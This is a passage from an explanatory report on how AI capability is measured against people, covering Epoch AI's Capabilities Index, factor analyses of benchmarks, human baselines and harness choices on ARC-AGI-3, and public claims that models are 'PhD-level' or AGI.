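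An average can also mislead the people who use a system. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model to a bridge in which the pylons are its knowledge and the planks between them are its guesses. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long, sagging ones. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 6.8 metres. The average of 5 would mislead a person who considered anything over 6 metres unsafe.

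Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This may help explain why models keep surprising users with mistakes even as their average scores improve. Users who knew where a model was reliable could use it only for those tasks, so this information can be valuable even if the model stays the same.

This argument is theoretical and assumes a benchmark that counts each span equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would give the right average, but users still could not tell from that average which of their own tasks were risky.

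### Do models' abilities rise together?

Combining abilities into one grade is less arbitrary if the abilities are correlated across models. If models ranked in the same order on every ability, any positive weights would give the same overall ranking. Researchers have looked for such correlations with factor analysis and similar methods, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of psychological tests.

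Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Scores on every pair of 12 tests, which covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single strong factor in a newer set of models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute studied how the pattern changed as new models came out.

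| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, one factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. These results are good evidence that a single number can summarise much of the difference between language models on common benchmarks. But the benchmarks are less varied than human intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac used none that covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They also expected to find four narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as the theory of human intelligence suggests, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

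A common factor does not have to be a common ability. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated, because both increase with age. Likewise, newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, which is like comparing children of the same age. One factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation, so progress over time only partly explains the correlations between benchmarks.

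Model size is another possibility. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. Parameter count therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in general ability, and the benefit of extra parameters was smaller for larger models. But parameter count is a crude measure of the resources that go into a model, and the study had no data on the amount or quality of training text.

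Shared training data is harder to rule out. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text and try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Their models may have similar strengths because they were trained on similar material. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a model has learned rather than how well it handles something new.

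The cause of the correlation may not matter much to someone who only wants to summarise existing models. It matters more for future models, because a correlation that comes from similar training could weaken when developers change how they train. This may have already happened. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models began to appear. The later group contained just four models, so the evidence is weak.

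Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the general factor. Hard mathematics and PhD-level science were positively correlated, as were coding and school-level arithmetic, but seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialisation, but the method produces mostly negative correlations. When all the benchmarks depend on the general factor about equally, as here, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. For five benchmarks, that forces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two positive clusters are better evidence of specialisation than the negative average.

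Models can rank differently on two tests even when their scores are strongly correlated. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce in answer to 155 scientific questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.76 with those on a similar test of general creativity, but the rankings differed. Anthropic's models did better on the scientific questions than their general creativity would suggest. Combinations of several models also beat any single model, which would be less likely if the models differed only in overall ability.

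### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one of the most developed attempts to put language models on a single scale. It is designed to compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks, since most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

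The model of a benchmark score is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When *C* equals *D*, the score is 50%. In the first version, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark where *D* is 2 and *α* is 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

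A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model from 2021 and one from 2025 may have no test in common, but they can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them.

Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty does not change the predicted scores, and neither does stretching the scale while shrinking each *α* to match. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, saying that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is meaningless. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The index also has no maximum and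 no point that represents AGI, so it cannot show what percentage of the way to AGI a model has come.

The index shows that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, slightly before the reasoning models came out. Models also hold the top score for less time. GPT-4 held it for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

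The index predicts more than the scores that went into it. Ho and colleagues compared capability with METR's time horizons, which come from separate tasks. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical individual benchmark explained 62%. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But the index covers only computer-based benchmarks, so Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was too generous when he presented it in a talk as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress".

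A single number predicted results on some individual benchmarks less well. Claude models scored higher than expected on a coding test and lower on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a second component in the scores, a pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that it called "Claudiness". Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

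The result depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight. The share of tasks in "Levels of AGI" has the same problem. Developers may also train their models for particular tests or publish only their best results. Epoch tries to limit this by running some tests itself and requiring at least four benchmark results for each model.

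Small differences in score mean little. The uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about six months of progress at the recent rate. A model's score can also change when Epoch adds new data, even if the model's own results have not changed. In simulations where progress was steady, Ho and colleagues' method reported an acceleration 38% of the time, so the index is better used as an early warning of acceleration than as proof of it. Other evidence, including the METR trend, does support the 2024 acceleration.

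Fithian notes that Epoch can combine many different benchmarks in its index because it does not tie the scale to any outside quantity, but this makes the scores harder to interpret than METR's time horizons. A time horizon of four hours has a practical meaning on its own, while a score of 154 on Epoch's index only makes sense next to other models' scores.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival composite score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which was 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The company keeps some of the test material private to make the scores harder to game. The choice between the two composites may not matter much for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used Epoch's index for its main analysis. Two of its central results had the same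 direction when it used the Artificial Analysis index instead.

### Adding people to the scale

A single scale is much less convincing when it covers people as well as models. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 easy but score close to chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities for each model and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

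| Ability | The best AI systems of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, mainly visual puzzles | Probably above the average person but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities, such as long software tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because nobody had run the main ones on the newest models |

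The four-ability version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. They caution that the science result probably reflects recalling facts from a whole field more than doing research.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. To get a stable answer from so little data, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The analysis also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra.

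*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also tested whether strong abilities can make up for weak ones. Its formula allows this by adding up a test-taker's abilities, weighted by how much each one matters for a benchmark. The researchers tried a version in which each benchmark requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. A version between the two made worse predictions than the original. This slightly favours compensation, though only on benchmarks, which rarely test whether a system can carry out a whole job over weeks.

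### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* first rates each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of several abilities. Testers can then build a model's ability profile from how its success changes as each demand rises. Morris and colleagues describe these scales as an alternative to tracking benchmark scores.

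Such a profile could predict performance better than an average. Suppose a question about a rare disease requires level 4 knowledge but only level 1 reasoning. Suppose also that Model C can handle questions that require knowledge up to level 4.5 and reasoning up to level 2, while Model D can handle knowledge up to level 3 and reasoning up to level 5. Model D has the higher average, but Model C is more likely to answer correctly.

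Raters can judge the demands of a new task before any model has tried it, whereas Epoch's method needs results from several models to estimate a new benchmark's difficulty. A demand profile could therefore help an employer decide whether a model suits a job, which neither an overall grade nor a list of benchmark scores does well.

Raters may disagree, and a task may require something that none of the scales covers. Turning the profile into an overall grade also still requires choosing weights and an exponent.

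### What would justify a single grade

A single grade would be justified if it predicted systems' performance on new tasks almost as accurately as their full profiles did. Researchers could test this by fitting both to the same results and then using each to predict performance on tasks they had left out. The tasks would have to test known weaknesses such as long-term memory, because a grade that works only where models are similar is not very informative. The models should be of similar age and size but come from different developers, so that the grade could not succeed merely by separating old or small models from new or large ones.

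The grade would also need to remain valid as training methods changed. To support claims about human-level AI, it would have to predict people's results on the same tasks. The evidence so far supports a rough grade for comparing language models with one another, but no single scale has worked for both models and people.

Compensability could be an empirical question too. Researchers could give real jobs to systems with the same arithmetic mean but different profiles, and find the value of *p* that best predicts which ones succeed. That value would be close to 1 if the uneven systems did as well as the balanced ones, and much lower if the uneven systems kept failing because of their weakest ability.

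The answer would probably vary from job to job. A shop manager needs to remember last month's work, but a translator of short documents does not. If the best value of *p* and the best weights were similar for most kinds of work, one grade could cover them all. If they differed greatly, an employer would do better with a separate grade for each job.

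## Which people, tools and test conditions make a fair comparison?

Whether a grade covers one job or many, a claim that AI has reached the human level depends on which people took the test, what tools they had and how long they had to finish. Changing any of these can move the same AI system from below the human level to above it.

### Three versions of "human"

| Scheme | Human standard |
|---|---|
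| Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" | Adults who have the skill that the task requires |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult (a description, not a sample) |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults who finished at least upper secondary school |

Suppose an AI translates letters from Japanese. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, 50 can read Japanese, and the AI translates better than ten of them. It also outperforms the 950 who can't read Japanese, which puts it at the 96th percentile of the sample. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with the 50 who read Japanese. Among them it is at the 20th percentile, well short of Competent. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not test it on Japanese, since a well-educated adult doesn't need to know the language.

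The choice of people matters most for skills that few people have learned. Nearly every adult can remember the name of someone they met yesterday, so the three standards are almost the same for that task, and an AI that cannot do it meets none of them.

In practice, researchers often use whatever human scores are available. *VISTA* (2026) compares AI systems with people on three sets of visual tasks, but the human scores for each set come from quite different groups: 486 members of the public, 106 online participants, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

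### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. A score of 100% is supposed to represent human performance, so the choice of people used to set that baseline matters as much as the choice of harness.

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes. The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

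ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. It revised or dropped games that fewer people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. For one game, everyone who tried it succeeded, but for another, only two of 14 people did. In total, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, so a typical participant could not finish every game.

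ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how these attempts become a baseline. For each level of a game, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the median. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the slower of the middle two. The AI's score for a level it completes is

(human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum slightly above 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where the median person took 10 therefore gets 25%. A level that it fails counts as zero, and later levels have more weight.

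Astra's score of 62.7% does not mean that it finished 62.7% of the games. A system that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the median person would get about the same score, and a system that matched people on some levels and failed the rest might too.

People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. If only two people out of 14 finish a game, the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level. This resembles Morris and colleagues' standard, because it counts only people who turned out to have the skill. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%, a figure closer to Burnell and colleagues' approach of counting the whole sample. An AI that scored 60% on the same games would be better than the average tester but worse than the typical person who succeeded.

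Even Astra's 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, but the two figures may not be comparable. The estimate appears alongside results for the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on private ones. ARC Prize's April paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, whereas its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the set it used for Astra.

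### Why Astra has two scores

Models such as Astra reason privately before each reply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses that treat this reasoning differently. With the Standard harness, the model can carry notes forward to its next move but loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning between moves. It also summarises long conversations to save space, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

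ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
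| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Each of the famous scores is the best of six, and they come from different effort settings. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance, but the gap between the harnesses is much too large to be explained that way.

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The harness gave Sol its past moves and some brief notes but not its earlier reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again before every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

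OpenAI concludes that a benchmark measures its settings as well as the model, and recommends testing models with the settings its products use.

ARC Prize had a good reason for preferring a plain harness. Before the launch, it asked researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because success with them does not carry over reliably to new games. Scores achieved with them also partly reflect the designers' intelligence rather than the model's.

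That objection is much weaker for a harness that only preserves the model's own reasoning, because that reasoning contains no hints from anyone else. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew a similar distinction in July, ruling out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported them and the cost.

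ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. With those features and maximum effort, Astra took an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize says this surpasses human parity in action efficiency, but does not call Astra AGI.

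The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and erasing those thoughts after every action would be a poor way to test how well a person learns. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, though a common interface may still suit some models more than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's connection already offered.

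The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning, so the harness alone does not explain Astra's 99.9%. In ARC Prize's official results without the Provider Adapter, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the model itself improved greatly. But the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* exaggerates the improvement by putting Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI mentions Astra's harness in a footnote, but not that Sol's score came from a different one.

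### Does the grade belong to the model or the system?

An employer buying an AI product cares about the whole system, while a researcher who wants to know whether a new model learns better than the old one should test both with the same harness (the software around the model). They can read the same test results differently and both be right, provided each says whether they are grading the system or the model.

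The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. Outside researchers first applied this technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. If that happens, a rule against outside help would penalise a technique until a developer built it into a model, and then count it as the model's own ability.

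Tools that a model makes for itself also complicate the comparison. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Astra deserves credit for writing them, but the human testers could not run code. ARC Prize therefore treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

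Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tools as the AI. This is sensible, but testers still have to decide which tools to allow. Calculators would defeat the purpose of a mental arithmetic test, but banning them from an accounting test would make it unlike the work accountants do.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI and people, describes a medical study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The result is good evidence that the system beats unaided generalists on unusually hard cases, but not that it is four times as good as doctors at their normal work, where they can look things up and ask a specialist.

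If people are allowed to use a search engine, perhaps they should also have an AI assistant. The test would then compare an AI with a person working with an AI, which is useful to an employer but a poor way to judge whether the AI matches a human mind. The assistant also might not raise the human score. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, although most of the experiments predate modern language models.

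Taking away tools that people are used to may also lower the human score. In one study, experienced doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The finding is disputed because the two groups of patients differed. But if people do lose skills this way, AI could overtake the "unaided human" without improving.

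The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person always has it to hand and trusts what it contains. Margondai and colleagues point out that AI answers need checking, so an AI assistant fits this description less well than a notebook does. Someone who accepts the argument could still want to know how well the person would do without the notebook.

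### What a single try hides

Google's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models can answer easy questions reliably. According to the company's announcement, it has 544 questions, in text and images, that cover 20 basic capabilities. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues (2026) give results for 18 models in the technical report *Humanity's First Exam*. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, their average fell to 86%.

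A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets 97 out of 100 questions right on each of five tries. If it always misses the same three, it is consistently right on 97. If it misses three different questions each time, it is consistently right on only 85. If every answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, the expected figure is

0.97<sup>5</sup> ≈ 86%

The single-try score is the same in all three cases, but the user needs different precautions. Someone who knows that a model always misreads neon signs can avoid asking it about them. Users can't avoid random mistakes this way, but they can catch many of them by asking several times and comparing the answers. Repeating the question would not help with neon signs, because the model would be wrong every time.

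The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues developed its questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. People make slips too. A fair comparison would give them the same repeated questions and require the same consistency. (METR's 50% and 80% time horizons show a similar drop for longer tasks.)

### Time, money and faulty tests

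Whether AI or people score higher can depend on how long the test lasts. In one set of research-engineering tasks that Margondai and colleagues discuss, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Reporting only one of these results would have been misleading. The results were published by early 2025, and the point at which people overtake AI has probably moved since then.

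Mathematics competitions are a cleaner example. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard working from the problems' ordinary wording and within the human time limit. The problems were new, and the result was officially certified. Even without the higher score, the second result would support a much stronger comparison with the contestants.

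Cost comparisons depend on which costs they include. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so the AI cost roughly 27 times as much. Counting only the energy a person's brain uses, ARC Prize estimates the human cost at less than a tenth of a cent per game. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra results cost more than that.

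Leaked questions can give an AI an advantage that people taking the test for the first time do not have. ARC-AGI-2 represents the colours in its puzzles as numbers. ARC Prize did not tell Gemini 3 Deep Think which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning matched them correctly anyway. This suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles, though not necessarily the private ones in the test. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones. It also forbids AI companies from keeping the test data and bars models from searching the web during the test.

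Some tests also have wrong answers in their answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would therefore score at most 84%. The researchers had selected questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

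Human scores also depend on how mistakes are counted. When researchers created GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields scored 65%. The figure rises to 74% if mistakes the experts identified themselves are discounted, according to Margondai and colleagues. A model that scored 70% would be above the human level by the first method and below it by the second.

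On ARC-AGI-2, some people solved essentially every puzzle, but only 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* asks why the human baseline was so low and notes that in some cases only two to five out of nine people found the intended solution. A low baseline may mean that a puzzle was hard, that it was ambiguous, or that people were not trying. Testers can tell these explanations apart only by looking at the wrong answers and how people worked.

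Margondai and colleagues also warn that most of the striking comparisons come from companies testing their own systems. They cite a large review that found weaknesses in nearly all the benchmarks it examined, either in how researchers defined what they were measuring or in how well the tasks represented it. Choosing the human sample carefully does not correct these weaknesses.

### What a human-level result should report

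For readers to be able to check a claim of human-level performance, the report should give:

- how many people took the test, how the testers recruited and paid them, and whom they excluded
- whether the human score is an average, a median or the best result, and whether people who failed count towards it
- the tools, instructions, practice and time that the people and the AI had
- the exact version of the model, its harness and its effort setting
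- how many times the AI took the test, how much its results varied, and whether the published score is the average or the best
- what each attempt cost
- whether the AI could have seen the questions in training, and who checked the answers
- who ran the test and who paid for it

ARC Prize's account of Astra meets most of these requirements. It gives both harnesses, all six effort settings, the costs and the human baseline, and readers can watch replays of the games. The main gaps are repeated runs and full human data for the private games that Astra played. ARC Prize has released human replays only for the public games. Publishing the private replays would expose the games, but ARC Prize could still report how many people tried each game and how many finished it.

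## What public claims of "PhD-level" AI and AGI have meant

Few public claims about AI are that detailed. Most people hear how capable a model is from a launch event, a podcast or a social media post. The speaker usually compares the model with a stage of schooling or announces that AGI has arrived.

### From preschooler to PhD

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described OpenAI's GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size could produce an AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Sam Altman used a different set of grades when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

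| Model | Aschenbrenner's grade | Altman's grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-school student | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | PhD-level expert in any subject |

The two men assigned GPT-3 to school grades several years apart, which suggests that neither based the grade on a test. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, Aschenbrenner relied mostly on examples of what the models could write. For GPT-4, he also had exam results, including college admission tests on which it outscored most students.

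Aschenbrenner's main chart showed "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The school grades were labels beside it. Researchers can estimate the growth in computing power, but nobody had shown that the step from preschooler to elementary pupil was the same size as the next one, so the trend could not show which label came next. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors shared his expectations.

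Grading AI systems by school level also assumes they have abilities that every child has. A preschooler can recognise a friend she met yesterday, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of zero for storing new memories. GPT-2, however, wrote paragraphs that no preschooler could write.

The best evidence for calling GPT-5 "PhD-level" came from exams such as GPQA, on which the leading models of the time outscored experts in the relevant fields. But people earn a doctorate through years of original research, and GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people only a few hours. R&D World later described a considerable backlash to the model's release.

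In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, according to Huxiu. The mathematician who maintains the list of problems replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions others had already published, and OpenAI deleted the post. Ten months later, an internal OpenAI model did solve ten open problems, so the "PhD-level" claim was about a year early for mathematics. The later result is little evidence about subjects in which a doctorate requires experiments or fieldwork.

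### The first claims that AGI had arrived

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They thought the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. Their definition of intelligence came from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists and included the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience. Their evidence was mostly a long series of examples, including mathematics, computer code and a unicorn that the model drew by writing code.

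Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they did not have that version of the model. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that the model planned poorly and did not learn from experience, so it lacked two of the abilities in their own definition. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote, without the hedge, that AGI was already here. They judged it by breadth, and Musser reports that they cited language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas, whose employer, Google, also sells such models, now describes language as "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to a much wider range of tasks. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language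 models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson, they concluded that current language models are AGI "by reasonable standards". They argued that AGI requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or superhuman skill.

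While they were debating the question, other researchers at the university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The researchers had told the model to adopt a human persona. The result is strong evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence about whether it can do a person's job.

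### "AGI has arrived", twice in one year

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that an AI would count as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," according to Geo.tv (2026). He had in mind an AI agent that creates a hugely popular app that then "kind of dies away", as R&D World quotes him. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

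Huang answered an easier question than Fridman had asked, since running a successful company usually means keeping it going. His example was also hypothetical. He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, but named none that had built a billion-dollar business.

The next claims followed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. But Fried (2026) reports in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

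Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that either Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but it had not happened that way.

OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not call Astra AGI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more cautious than Brockman, writing that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as a poorly defined, "irrelevant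 marketing term". The company therefore got the publicity of an AGI announcement without having to show that Astra met its charter's definition.

Three days after the launch, Huang posted that AGI had arrived, without defining it. He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. An earlier version of the post, which he deleted, gave the figure as 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that on an earnings call in August he had called AGI a senseless milestone and also said that it had already arrived for certain tasks.

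### What the critics dispute

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had provided "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as Forrester quotes him. Other critics disagreed with the claim either because they expected Astra to fail at particular things or because they meant something different by "AGI".

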